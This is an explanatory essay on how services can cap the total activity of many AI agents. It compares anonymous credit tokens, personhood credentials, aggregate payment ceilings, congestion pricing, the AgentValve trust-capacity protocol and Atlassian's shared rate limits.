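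Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. If an agent has 12 credits and wants to make a request that costs 3, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that the balance covers the cost without revealing anything else. One way to prove this is to show that the remaining 9 credits are a sum of some of the numbers 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is impossible for a negative balance. The website doesn't learn which numbers the agent used.

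The website then cancels the old credential and helps the agent create a new one with 9 credits, without seeing the balance. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) calls this replacement a refund. Two copies of the agent cannot both use the old credential, because it stops working as soon as one of them spends from it. This resembles the atomic reservation in an operator's ledger, except that the website enforces it without knowing whose budget it is.

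The agent has to wait for each refund before spending again. If the refund arrives with the reply, and each reply takes three seconds, forty requests take two minutes instead of the three seconds they would take in parallel. The website may be able to resend a lost refund, but if it has deleted its record, the agent needs a new credential.

The wait also lets the website refuse the refund if a request looks like part of an attack. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that a user whose behaviour is only slightly odd runs out sooner but doesn't lose access immediately.

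ACT enforces the queue separately for each credential. Schlesinger and Meunier allow a user to hold several, and suggest that software with none available can either wait or request another. If the attester approves every request, forty agents can have forty balances and never queue. So ACT can prevent two agents from spending the same balance, but it relies on the attester to limit how many balances one person receives.

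### What the calculations cost

Cloudflare timed several schemes in October 2025. The totals below add up its measurements for 1,000 requests. VOPRF is another type of single-use Privacy Pass token, which only someone with the issuer's secret key can check.

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Total server time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens, blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms | 812 KB |
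| Single-use tokens, VOPRF | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms | 160 KB |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms | 289 KB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 KB |

ARC and ACT move almost all the server's work from issuing credentials to checking them. Single-use VOPRF tokens take less server time overall than either, but blind RSA tokens, which Cloudflare describes as the most widely used option, take more. Cloudflare's conclusion that single-use tokens need less server time overall is therefore true of VOPRF but not of blind RSA.

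Checking an ACT request takes about 1.8 milliseconds and roughly 2 kilobytes of data. This overhead would be negligible for a service that runs a language model for several seconds per request. It might matter for a website that returns small pages from memory, since one processor core could check only about 560 requests per second.

Both ARC and ACT also require the issuer and the website to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at websites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

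### Proposals still in flux

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted ARC as a working group project in February 2026 and dropped it on 22 July. According to the published history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group couldn't find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. Someone could record ARC tokens today and use a future quantum computer to work out which came from the same person. The blinding in the RSA example doesn't have this weakness, because the records fit every possible match equally well. A quantum computer could still forge the RSA signatures.

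ARC's cancellation affects proposals that use it, such as *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (April 2026) by Rescorla and Barnes. In their system, an attester first checks a bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company. The bot can then prove to any website that it passed, without revealing its name, and receive one ARC credential per period. Rescorla and Barnes note that other cryptography could replace ARC.

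ACT is at an earlier formal stage. The February 2026 version was a proposal by two individuals, at Google and Cloudflare, not a working group project, and it was due to expire that August unless renewed. Schlesinger's slides in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* reported that both companies were exploring its use to limit AI agents.

In June 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a design called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which grew out of a workshop in May with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. PACT is based on the observation that a rate limit works only if it is tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number, or an account in good standing.

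An organisation that can vouch for something scarce acts as an "Anchor" and gives its users anonymous tokens called Endorsements. A VPN company, for instance, could endorse its paying subscribers. When a subscriber visits a new website, their browser exchanges an Endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, much like an ACT credential. The "Moderator", which manages this balance, may be the website itself or a service that many websites share.

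The Moderator learns that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one, since even that would reveal something about the user. It therefore has to give every newcomer the same starting balance. If it trusts both a bank and a free email provider, it can't give the bank's customers more, so it has to set a balance low enough to be safe to give to people with free email accounts. It can raise the balance later for users who behave well.

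An agent could use its user's credentials, leaving the user accountable for what it does, or an operator could act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, if websites trust the operator. When Mozilla published the design, it had not yet submitted specifications to the standards bodies, and it said the system still needed a thorough security and privacy analysis.

### The same allowance at every website

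These schemes usually limit what a user can do at each website. If a credential allows 100 requests a day per website, its holder can make 100,000 requests a day across 1,000 websites. That may be fine if each limit is meant to protect one website's servers. Per-website limits are much less helpful against a spam campaign, because ten comments on each of 1,000 forums add up to 10,000.

Someone with *a* credentials, each good for *N* uses at each of *m* websites, can use them *a × N × m* times in total. With three credentials, the spammer can post 30,000 comments. Rescorla and Barnes point out that two users who visit different websites can also collude to exceed the limits. If one collects news and the other collects prices, each can use the other's spare allowance and so double their own uses at the sites they visit.

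Adding up one person's use across websites normally requires linking their visits, which the cryptography is meant to prevent. PACT partly gets around this by letting websites that share a Moderator draw on the same hidden balance. Someone who misbehaves on one website then loses access to all of them. This makes evasion harder, but it also gives the Moderator a great deal of power and means that one website's mistake can lock a user out of the others. Cloudflare raises the same concern about a version of ARC with revocation, since behaviour that breaks one website's rules may be acceptable to another.

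### Who checks that each user gets one allowance?

However good the cryptography is, a website has to trust the attester to give each user only one allowance. In Cloudflare's example, the attester is the AI platform, which recognises users by their accounts. It may therefore give someone with forty accounts forty allowances, all validly signed. The platform also profits from those accounts while deciding how carefully to look for duplicates, much as Ticketmaster did with its brokers. Cloudflare expects platforms to stay honest for fear of losing the issuer's trust.

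Website privacy certificates are a discouraging precedent. Chan, Wei and colleagues report that TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because websites with something to hide had the most to gain from being certified.

With PACT, a website also can't see which Anchor vouched for an abusive user. Mozilla proposes a way to calculate the total abuse associated with each Anchor from encrypted reports. This could expose an Anchor that gives Endorsements to almost anyone, but it is unlikely to reveal one person with a few extra accounts at an otherwise careful Anchor.

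Anonymity also removes some of the clues services use to detect evasion today. Anthropic found the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts by comparing prompts, payments and timing across accounts. A website that receives unlinkable tokens can't make most of those comparisons. It may still see internet addresses and payment details, but Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that patterns of misuse become harder to spot. If the attester is weak, limits could be easier to evade in an anonymous system than with ordinary accounts.

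### One credential per person

Personhood credentials are meant to let an attester vouch for people instead of accounts. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out two requirements. An issuer may give each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder must be able to use it without anyone, including the issuer, tracing them across services.

The holder has a different pseudonym at each service and keeps it there, which makes counting easier than with single-use tokens. A forum can see that the same unknown person has posted ten comments today, but not what that person does on other forums. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also delegate a credential to AI agents, so that a service knows a real person is behind them.

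World, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, distinguishes people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. In March 2026 it introduced AgentKit, which lets all of a verified person's agents share one allowance. If a website offers ten free searches per person, someone with forty agents gets ten searches in total, compared with 400 under a per-agent limit.

A personhood credential doesn't identify the agent. If one of a person's forty agents starts sending malformed requests, the website can block the person's pseudonym, but that also blocks the other 39. The website would need something like an agent ID to block only the faulty one.

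### Renting a credential

A person who has only one credential can still sell or rent it. The ticket broker Key Investment Group allegedly paid strangers $5 to set up an account, and many people might accept a similar offer for a credential they rarely use. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder is still using the credential. If the check is an occasional face scan, though, the holder can return for the scan and keep collecting rent. Checking at every use would be stricter, but it would prevent an agent from working while its user is asleep.

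Renting at least makes each extra identity cost money. If a credential rents for $5 a day, the employee who gains $10 from each extra $500 allowance would still rent one, but a spammer who earns 20 cents from each forum account would not. The price should also rise with demand, because each additional credential, unlike another agent instance, has to come from another real person.

Someone who rents out a credential also risks losing access to any service where the renter misbehaves. This risk deters people more when they value the service than when they never intended to use it.

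### Several issuers, and people without credentials

A single worldwide issuer could exclude people unfairly and would be a tempting target for governments and criminals, so Adler and colleagues favour several. But if a service accepts five issuers that can't compare their records, one person may obtain five credentials. They consider a small, known multiple acceptable. At worst, a limit of ten becomes fifty, which is still far better than no limit, and a service that wants a stricter limit can accept fewer issuers.

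Some people won't have a credential because they lack documents, live far from an issuer, or object to the process. PACT would let them fall back on existing methods such as solving CAPTCHAs or opening an account. This is fairer, but evaders can use the fallback too. If an agent can solve a CAPTCHA for a fraction of a cent, a new identity costs no more than that, however strict the other routes are. A service could give unverified users a smaller allowance, as Chan and colleagues suggest for agents without IDs. The allowance would have to be low enough that collecting hundreds of them isn't worthwhile, which may make it nearly useless to an honest person.

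Biometric systems raise a separate objection, because nobody can replace an iris after a data breach. Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting biometric data in March 2024. Worldcoin says it deletes the iris images and splits the numerical codes derived from them into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations. This reduces the damage from any one breach, though people still have to trust the device that takes the scan. An issuer of personhood credentials could rely on passports instead of biometrics, but it would then exclude people without passports and inherit any mistakes in the government's records.

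### Companies that need many agents

A limit per person doesn't fit a company that uses a purchasing agent at each of its forty warehouses. If all forty agents share the allowance of the IT manager who set them up, the company may not be able to order enough packing materials. If each warehouse manager delegates a credential, the company gets forty allowances. But then a company with more staff would get a larger allowance even if its business were no bigger, and a company could get more allowances by borrowing credentials from employees who have nothing to do with purchasing.

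Rescorla and Barnes would let attesters have different policies for different kinds of users. A website could give a higher limit to operators that an attester has confirmed as high-volume businesses. Everyone approved under the same policy would get the same limit, because an individual limit would help the website recognise the user who held it. A company with unusual needs would therefore have to accept the standard limit or give its name.

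The supplier would probably find it simpler to identify its customer by name. It already knows where to send the boxes and the invoice, so anonymity would protect little. It can open one account for the company, agree on a limit that suits forty warehouses, and count every agent's orders toward it. This is harder when an owner registers several companies to get several accounts. The supplier can check a business register to confirm that each company exists, but it would still have to decide whether they are all one customer, using tests of common control like those in banking and commodity law.

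## Can a limit be placed on the total outcome instead?

A limit on the total works without deciding which customers are really the same. Suppose the purchasing company tells its bank to pay any one new supplier at most $2,000 a day, whichever agent or account requests the payment. If *N* agents may each spend *L* and the ceiling is *C*, the supplier can receive at most the smaller of *N × L* and *C*.

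| Agents ordering from the supplier | What a limit of $500 per agent allows | What the bank will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $500 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 40 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $2,000 |

Adding more agents after the fourth makes no difference. The bank doesn't need to know who started the agents or whether anyone meant to get around a limit.

The ceiling holds only if every payment goes through the bank and the bank checks and updates the total in a single step, as the ledger for a shared budget must. Because the ceiling applies to each supplier separately, a fraudster posing as ten suppliers could still collect $2,000 under each name, or $20,000 in total. The company could instead cap its combined payments to all new suppliers at $2,000. Using more false names would not raise that limit, but honest new suppliers would have to compete with the fraudster for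 the same $2,000.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how the capacity is divided. Suppose a supplier's ordering system can handle 600 requests a minute. One company uses forty agents, another uses one, and each agent sends as many requests as it can. Dividing the capacity equally among agents gives the first company about 585 requests and the second about 15, while dividing it equally between companies gives each 300. Both methods protect the system from overload equally well, but dividing by company requires identifying which agents belong to the same company.

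### Sharing a link among connections

Internet links have long divided capacity much as this system would divide it among agents. Most internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, which slows each connection when a link is full, so connections over the same path get roughly equal speeds. Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, argued that this equality has little to do with fairness, because a person can open any number of connections. He compared it to calling food rations fair because the boxes are all the same size, however many boxes each person takes. People can also get more by keeping their connections open longer, and file-sharing programs were already doing both.

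Suppose a link carries 450 kilobits per second. One user wants to send 200 and another wants to send 300. With one connection each, an equal share would be 225, but the first user needs only 200, which leaves 250 for the second. Now suppose the second user splits the same traffic across ten connections of 30 each. An equal share for eleven connections is about 41, so each of the ten gets its full 30. The second user now gets 300, which leaves 150 for the first.

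Briscoe would instead count how much each user's traffic adds to congestion. In his example, both users send at full speed for half a second, so 500 kilobits per second arrive at a link that can carry 450. The link has to drop 10% of the data:

| | Sent in half a second | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 100 kilobits | 10 kilobits |
| Second user | 150 kilobits | 15 kilobits |

Each user's "congestion volume" is the amount of their data that is dropped. If the second user splits the traffic among ten connections, each connection loses 1.5 kilobits and the total is still 15, because a linear charge adds up to the same amount however the traffic is split.

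Congestion volume also differs from the total amount of data sent. A huge file that may use up a lot of the sender's allowance at the busiest time uses none of it when sent over an empty link at night, because it causes no congestion.

The theory came from Frank Kelly, who showed in 1997 that users who are charged for the congestion they cause end up sharing the network in the way that gives them the greatest total benefit. The result depends on assumptions about how much people value speed.

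### Someone still has to answer for the congestion

Briscoe repeatedly denied that he wanted to charge households for congestion. An internet provider could keep its flat monthly fee and include an allowance of congestion volume, much as some providers include a data allowance.

Routers can signal congestion by marking data instead of dropping it, but the marks reach the receiver's end of the connection, while the provider best placed to restrain the sender is at the sender's end. Briscoe described a possible solution called re-ECN, in which the sender attaches a credit to its data for the congestion it expects. Congestion along the way uses up the credit, and the network delivers the data only if the credit doesn't run out. In mid-2007, one known vulnerability in the design still had no fix.

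The provider must also have a customer whose allowance it can reduce. Briscoe concluded that fairness makes sense only between people or organisations with real-world identities, and he relied on customer accounts to identify them. In a mailing-list message quoted in Wroclawski's *why fair sharing?* (2007), Sergey Gorinsky also wanted to link fairness to the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would require a very different kind of network.

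Opening extra accounts matters less here than under a per-agent limit if each allowance comes with a paid subscription, because the customer pays for each additional allowance. But if the provider includes an allowance with every free trial, a customer can still get forty allowances by opening forty trials.

### In defence of rough equality

Floyd and Allman (2008) described *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* as a separate viewpoint rather than a rebuttal. They defended roughly equal speeds per connection as simple and good enough. The method requires very little of routers or of the contracts between providers, had worked for about 20 years, and gave everyone a reasonable chance of getting some capacity.

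They expected cost-based sharing to be hard to introduce. Routers would have to mark congested traffic, equipment near both ends of a connection would have to enforce the limits, and providers would have to rewrite their agreements with one another. They also doubted that most people wanted an internet where you get what you pay for, since richer users could then starve poorer ones of capacity when it was short. Briscoe answered that a university or a country could buy capacity at market rates and then divide it among its members as it liked.

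Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, raised the opposite objection. He expected providers, who want profit, to favour their most profitable customers instead of sharing out costs.

Floyd and Allman admitted that equal speeds were hard to enforce and that nobody had agreed on what should count as one connection. The existing safeguards were mostly rules of good behaviour, such as the web standard of the time, under which browsers were supposed to keep no more than two persistent connections open to any server. But Floyd and Allman knew of no reports that the internet suffered from frequent collapse or intolerable unfairness. This shows that a rule people could evade by splitting their traffic across connections can survive while most of them use software that doesn't exploit it. The evidence is less reassuring about AI agents because they can easily start more copies of themselves.

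Briscoe's draft expired in January 2008 without becoming an internet standard. The objection about wealth would still apply to an AI service, but the objection about deployment is weaker, because one company runs the computers, the meters and the customer accounts. That company could start charging for use at busy times without asking anyone else to change their equipment.

### Limiting the capacity of trust

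An open market for AI agents may have no provider that bills everyone. *AgentValve*, the payment protocol of October 2026, therefore sets limits on the trust links between agents. Each link has a capacity, which is the amount of money that one agent's trust in another can support. A payment must follow a chain of links from the buyer to the seller, each with enough unused capacity. A large payment can be split among several chains.

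In the paper's main example, A and C are honest, while B is dishonest and has created four false identities. Only two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest agents to B and its false identities. B can create thousands more identities and give the links among them a capacity of 1,000 each, but every payment from an honest agent must still cross one of those two links. Once two payments of 10 to false identities have filled both links, a third payment fails. The honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk at any time.

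The general bound is the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones. The paper proves this for every way of dividing the agents into those two groups, so the protocol doesn't need to identify the dishonest ones.

Software outside the blockchain finds a route for each payment. A program on the blockchain then checks the route, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in one step, which prevents two simultaneous payments from using the same trust. What happens to the reserved capacity depends on the buyer's feedback:

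- After positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller with a capacity equal to the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the capacity simply becomes available again.
- After negative feedback, the capacity is gone permanently.

If A pays 10 to one of B's identities, receives nothing and complains, the bound falls from 20 to 10. A doesn't get the money back, but B's identities have less trust left to exploit.

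A new seller starts with no incoming links. It can buy one from a trusted starting agent, or "TrustRoot", for a nonrefundable fee equal to the link's capacity. Forty false sellers each buying a $5 link would pay $200 in total for $200 of capacity. The TrustRoot also has a fixed budget for such links.

### How AgentValve performed

One test of AgentValve used a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The test marked five parts of the network as dishonest and attached up to 10,000 synthetic identities to each. Even with 10,000 identities attached to each part, AgentValve's exposure stayed at the original bound. It beat two simpler policies that relied on overall counts or values of good feedback.

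This result mainly confirms that the software matches the mathematics. The test fixed the amount of trust that honest agents placed in the dishonest region and varied only the number of identities in that region. It didn't measure how much trust a skilled attacker could gain from real buyers.

Approving a payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer on Ethereum. On a 50-cent purchase, that is 8% to 42% of the price. A payment over a chain of eight links cost more than eight times as much as an ordinary transfer.

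The protocol also rejected many honest payments. In a sample of 100 requests on the Ethereum-based network, it approved 50 when each payment could use up to eight chains of ten links. Another 44 exceeded the network's capacity under any settings, and the limits on chains blocked the remaining six. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the protocol approved every sampled payment with the same settings. A trust-based ceiling may therefore work well in a mature market but block much of the trade in a new one.

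A dishonest buyer can destroy trust that others need by making purchases through honest agents and then leaving negative feedback. The buyer first needs a link into the honest region, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and giving positive feedback. The paper proves that if a chain can have at most *H* links, the capacity destroyed between honest agents is at most *H − 1* times what dishonest agents have paid honest ones. With a maximum of six links, a buyer who has paid $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity.

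In an artificial network built to be as vulnerable as possible, the damage reached this bound exactly. On the Ethereum-based network, where narrow links often limited the damage, it averaged at most 3.6 times the amount paid. But a seller's refund doesn't remove the trust the payment created, so an attacker's real cost could be lower than the amount paid.

The guarantees assume that the TrustRoots are honest and that buyers recognise fraud and report it in time. The bound limits how much honest agents have at risk at any one time, not their total losses. If buyers lose $20 each week without reporting it, the capacity becomes available again each time, and they lose $1,040 in a year. A seller can also earn more trust by behaving well before it starts to cheat. A malicious buyer can tie up capacity until the feedback deadline and then reserve it again, so honest buyers can't use it.

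### Atlassian's shared allowance

A shared limit prevents overload, but one party can use all of it and shut out everyone else. Developers raised this objection when Atlassian, which makes the Jira project-tracking software, announced new limits for third-party apps built on its products.

Under Atlassian's *Rate limiting*, each app normally gets 65,000 points an hour, shared by all its customers. Different developers don't share an allowance. An app uses one point for each request, plus one for most items it reads and two for each user record, so listing a group of eight users uses 17 points. If 500 customers used an app equally, each would have 130 points an hour.

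In *2026 point-based rate limits*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, Scott Dudley warned that whenever one customer used up the allowance, the app could stop working for all the others for up to an hour. Another developer gave the example of a customer who moves more than 65,000 work items between projects. If the app makes one request per change, that job uses up the hour's allowance. The customer has done nothing wrong and may not know the limit exists. Others in the thread pointed out that a hostile customer could cause the same outage deliberately.

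Dudley suggested replacing the hourly allowance with about 1,083 points a minute, or slowing an app down instead of stopping it. With a per-minute allowance, a job that needs 20,000 points would take more than 18 minutes, but a customer who used up the allowance would lock others out only until the next minute. Chris Cairns of Digital Rose said his company already added short pauses between requests once an app had used half of what appeared to be a one-minute allowance. He didn't think this could work with an hourly allowance.

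Atlassian replied in the same thread that about 95% of apps had not exceeded the shared allowance in the past year. It promised to forgive occasional spikes and said a design that locked apps out for an hour "would not be acceptable". It had already moved qualifying apps with heavy use to separate allowances for each customer. Other developers could apply for the same arrangement, and their apps would get a grace period while Atlassian reviewed the applications.

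Atlassian's documentation, updated in June 2026, only partly matches this reassurance. It allows for brief or infrequent spikes, but it states that once an app exceeds its allowance, Atlassian denies all requests until the next hourly reset, with no gradual slowdown. An app that regularly exceeds its allowance can therefore still face the lockout developers feared.

The original complaints don't show how often this has happened, because they were predictions of outages. Developers wrote them before enforcement began on 2 March 2026, a month later than first planned.

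Separate allowances keep one customer from using up another's, but the total again grows with the number of customers. A customer on the Standard plan with 2,000 users gets 120,000 points an hour for each app with separate allowances, so 300 such customers using the same app get a combined 36 million. Even a customer on the free plan gets 65,000 an hour. Atlassian's limits on requests per second also apply to each customer separately, so it needs other protection against a surge across all of them.

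### Reserving part of the capacity

A service can combine a ceiling with a small guaranteed share for each customer. Suppose Atlassian reserved 65 points an hour for each of an app's 500 customers, or 32,500 in total, and let anyone use the other 32,500. One customer could then use at most 32,565 points, and every other customer would still have 65.

Guaranteed shares make extra accounts useful again, since someone with forty accounts could claim forty shares. The service could reserve shares only for customers it already knows and let strangers compete for the remaining capacity. An attacker with a thousand new accounts could then crowd out other newcomers, but not established customers. The service would need evidence about the customers it wants to protect, which is easier to get than proof that every stranger is a different person.

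Reserved capacity may sit idle while other customers wait. A service that handles short requests can lend out the idle capacity and reclaim it within seconds, but a company can't recover money that another warehouse has already spent.

### Raising the price near the ceiling

A service could also raise its price per request until total demand stays within the limit. Splitting requests across accounts wouldn't lower the bill, and customers who pay in advance wouldn't have to give their names.

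Briscoe based the price of congestion on the cost of relieving it. In his example, a 10-gigabit network card costs $1,000 and a 20-gigabit card about $1,400. If the cost rises smoothly between them, the eleventh gigabit costs about $50, half the average cost per gigabit. Customers who won't pay that much for extra capacity should cut back when the link is full.

This works for shortages of computing power, when a service can buy more capacity. It doesn't help when the ceiling is meant to prevent harm, as with the $2,000 that the purchasing company is willing to risk on new suppliers. A fraudster who keeps nearly all of each payment could outbid every honest supplier for that $2,000.

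### Stopping everything

If the total keeps rising despite these measures, a service can refuse all further requests. This is the most reliable way to keep the total under a limit, but it lets anyone who can trigger the stop interrupt service for everyone else.

A limit does less damage when it blocks a narrower set of actions. Atlassian's limits on requests per second block one customer's use of one function and leave the rest of the app working. Atlassian also limits changes to any single work item to 20 in two seconds and 100 in 30 seconds. An app that reaches either of these limits has to wait before changing that item again, but it can still change others.

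Whether a service should slow down or stop depends on what would happen if it let too much through. A web server can slow everyone down and catch up later. A bank that suspects its customers are paying a fraudster should probably hold all payments to that account, because a delay would harm an honest supplier less than theft would harm the bank's customers.

Restarts also need to be staggered. If forty agents all wait exactly 30 seconds before trying again, they return together and may cause another overload. Atlassian's sample code lengthens each wait by a random 70% to 130%, so these agents would instead wait between 51 and 69 seconds.

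### Too much demand, but no evasion

Total activity can exceed a safe level even if every agent has a different principal and nobody breaks a rule. Suppose 1,000 people each have one agent that checks a ticket seller's website once a minute, and the website can handle 600 requests a minute. A limit of one request per person per minute would not reduce the traffic, even with perfect identity checks, because all 1,000 people are real and each is within the limit.

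The seller could lower the limit per person to 0.6 requests per minute, but that would be too high if 2,000 people came and needlessly strict if only 100 did. A safe limit per person has to change with the number of people, whereas a ceiling of 600 on the total can stay fixed. The seller could divide the 600 equally among whoever is there, or hold a lottery.

Floyd and Allman noted that a sudden rush of ordinary users can degrade service for everyone on a link, just as a deliberate attack can. Some developers in the Atlassian dispute had customers who all did their quarterly planning at the same time, so the developers' apps used little on average but a great deal during those weeks. One developer objected that he couldn't tell his customers to stop planning at the same time.

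AI agents may make such coincidences more common, because many people can use the same software with the same default schedule. If each of the 1,000 agents checks the website every hour on the hour, 1,000 requests arrive at once and then none for an hour. Spread evenly, that would be about 17 requests a minute. The agent's developer can fix this by giving each copy a random starting time, even though the developer doesn't own the agents or decide what they buy. Atlassian similarly advises app developers to spread scheduled jobs over the hour.

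Payments can add up in the same way. If a forged catalogue fools purchasing agents at forty unrelated companies, each company may lose $500 without exceeding its own limit. The fraudster collects $20,000. None of the companies can see that total, but the bank that receives the money can. It could hold back anything above, say, $5,000 until customers confirm their goods have arrived. An honest new supplier with forty orders would also have to wait for its money.
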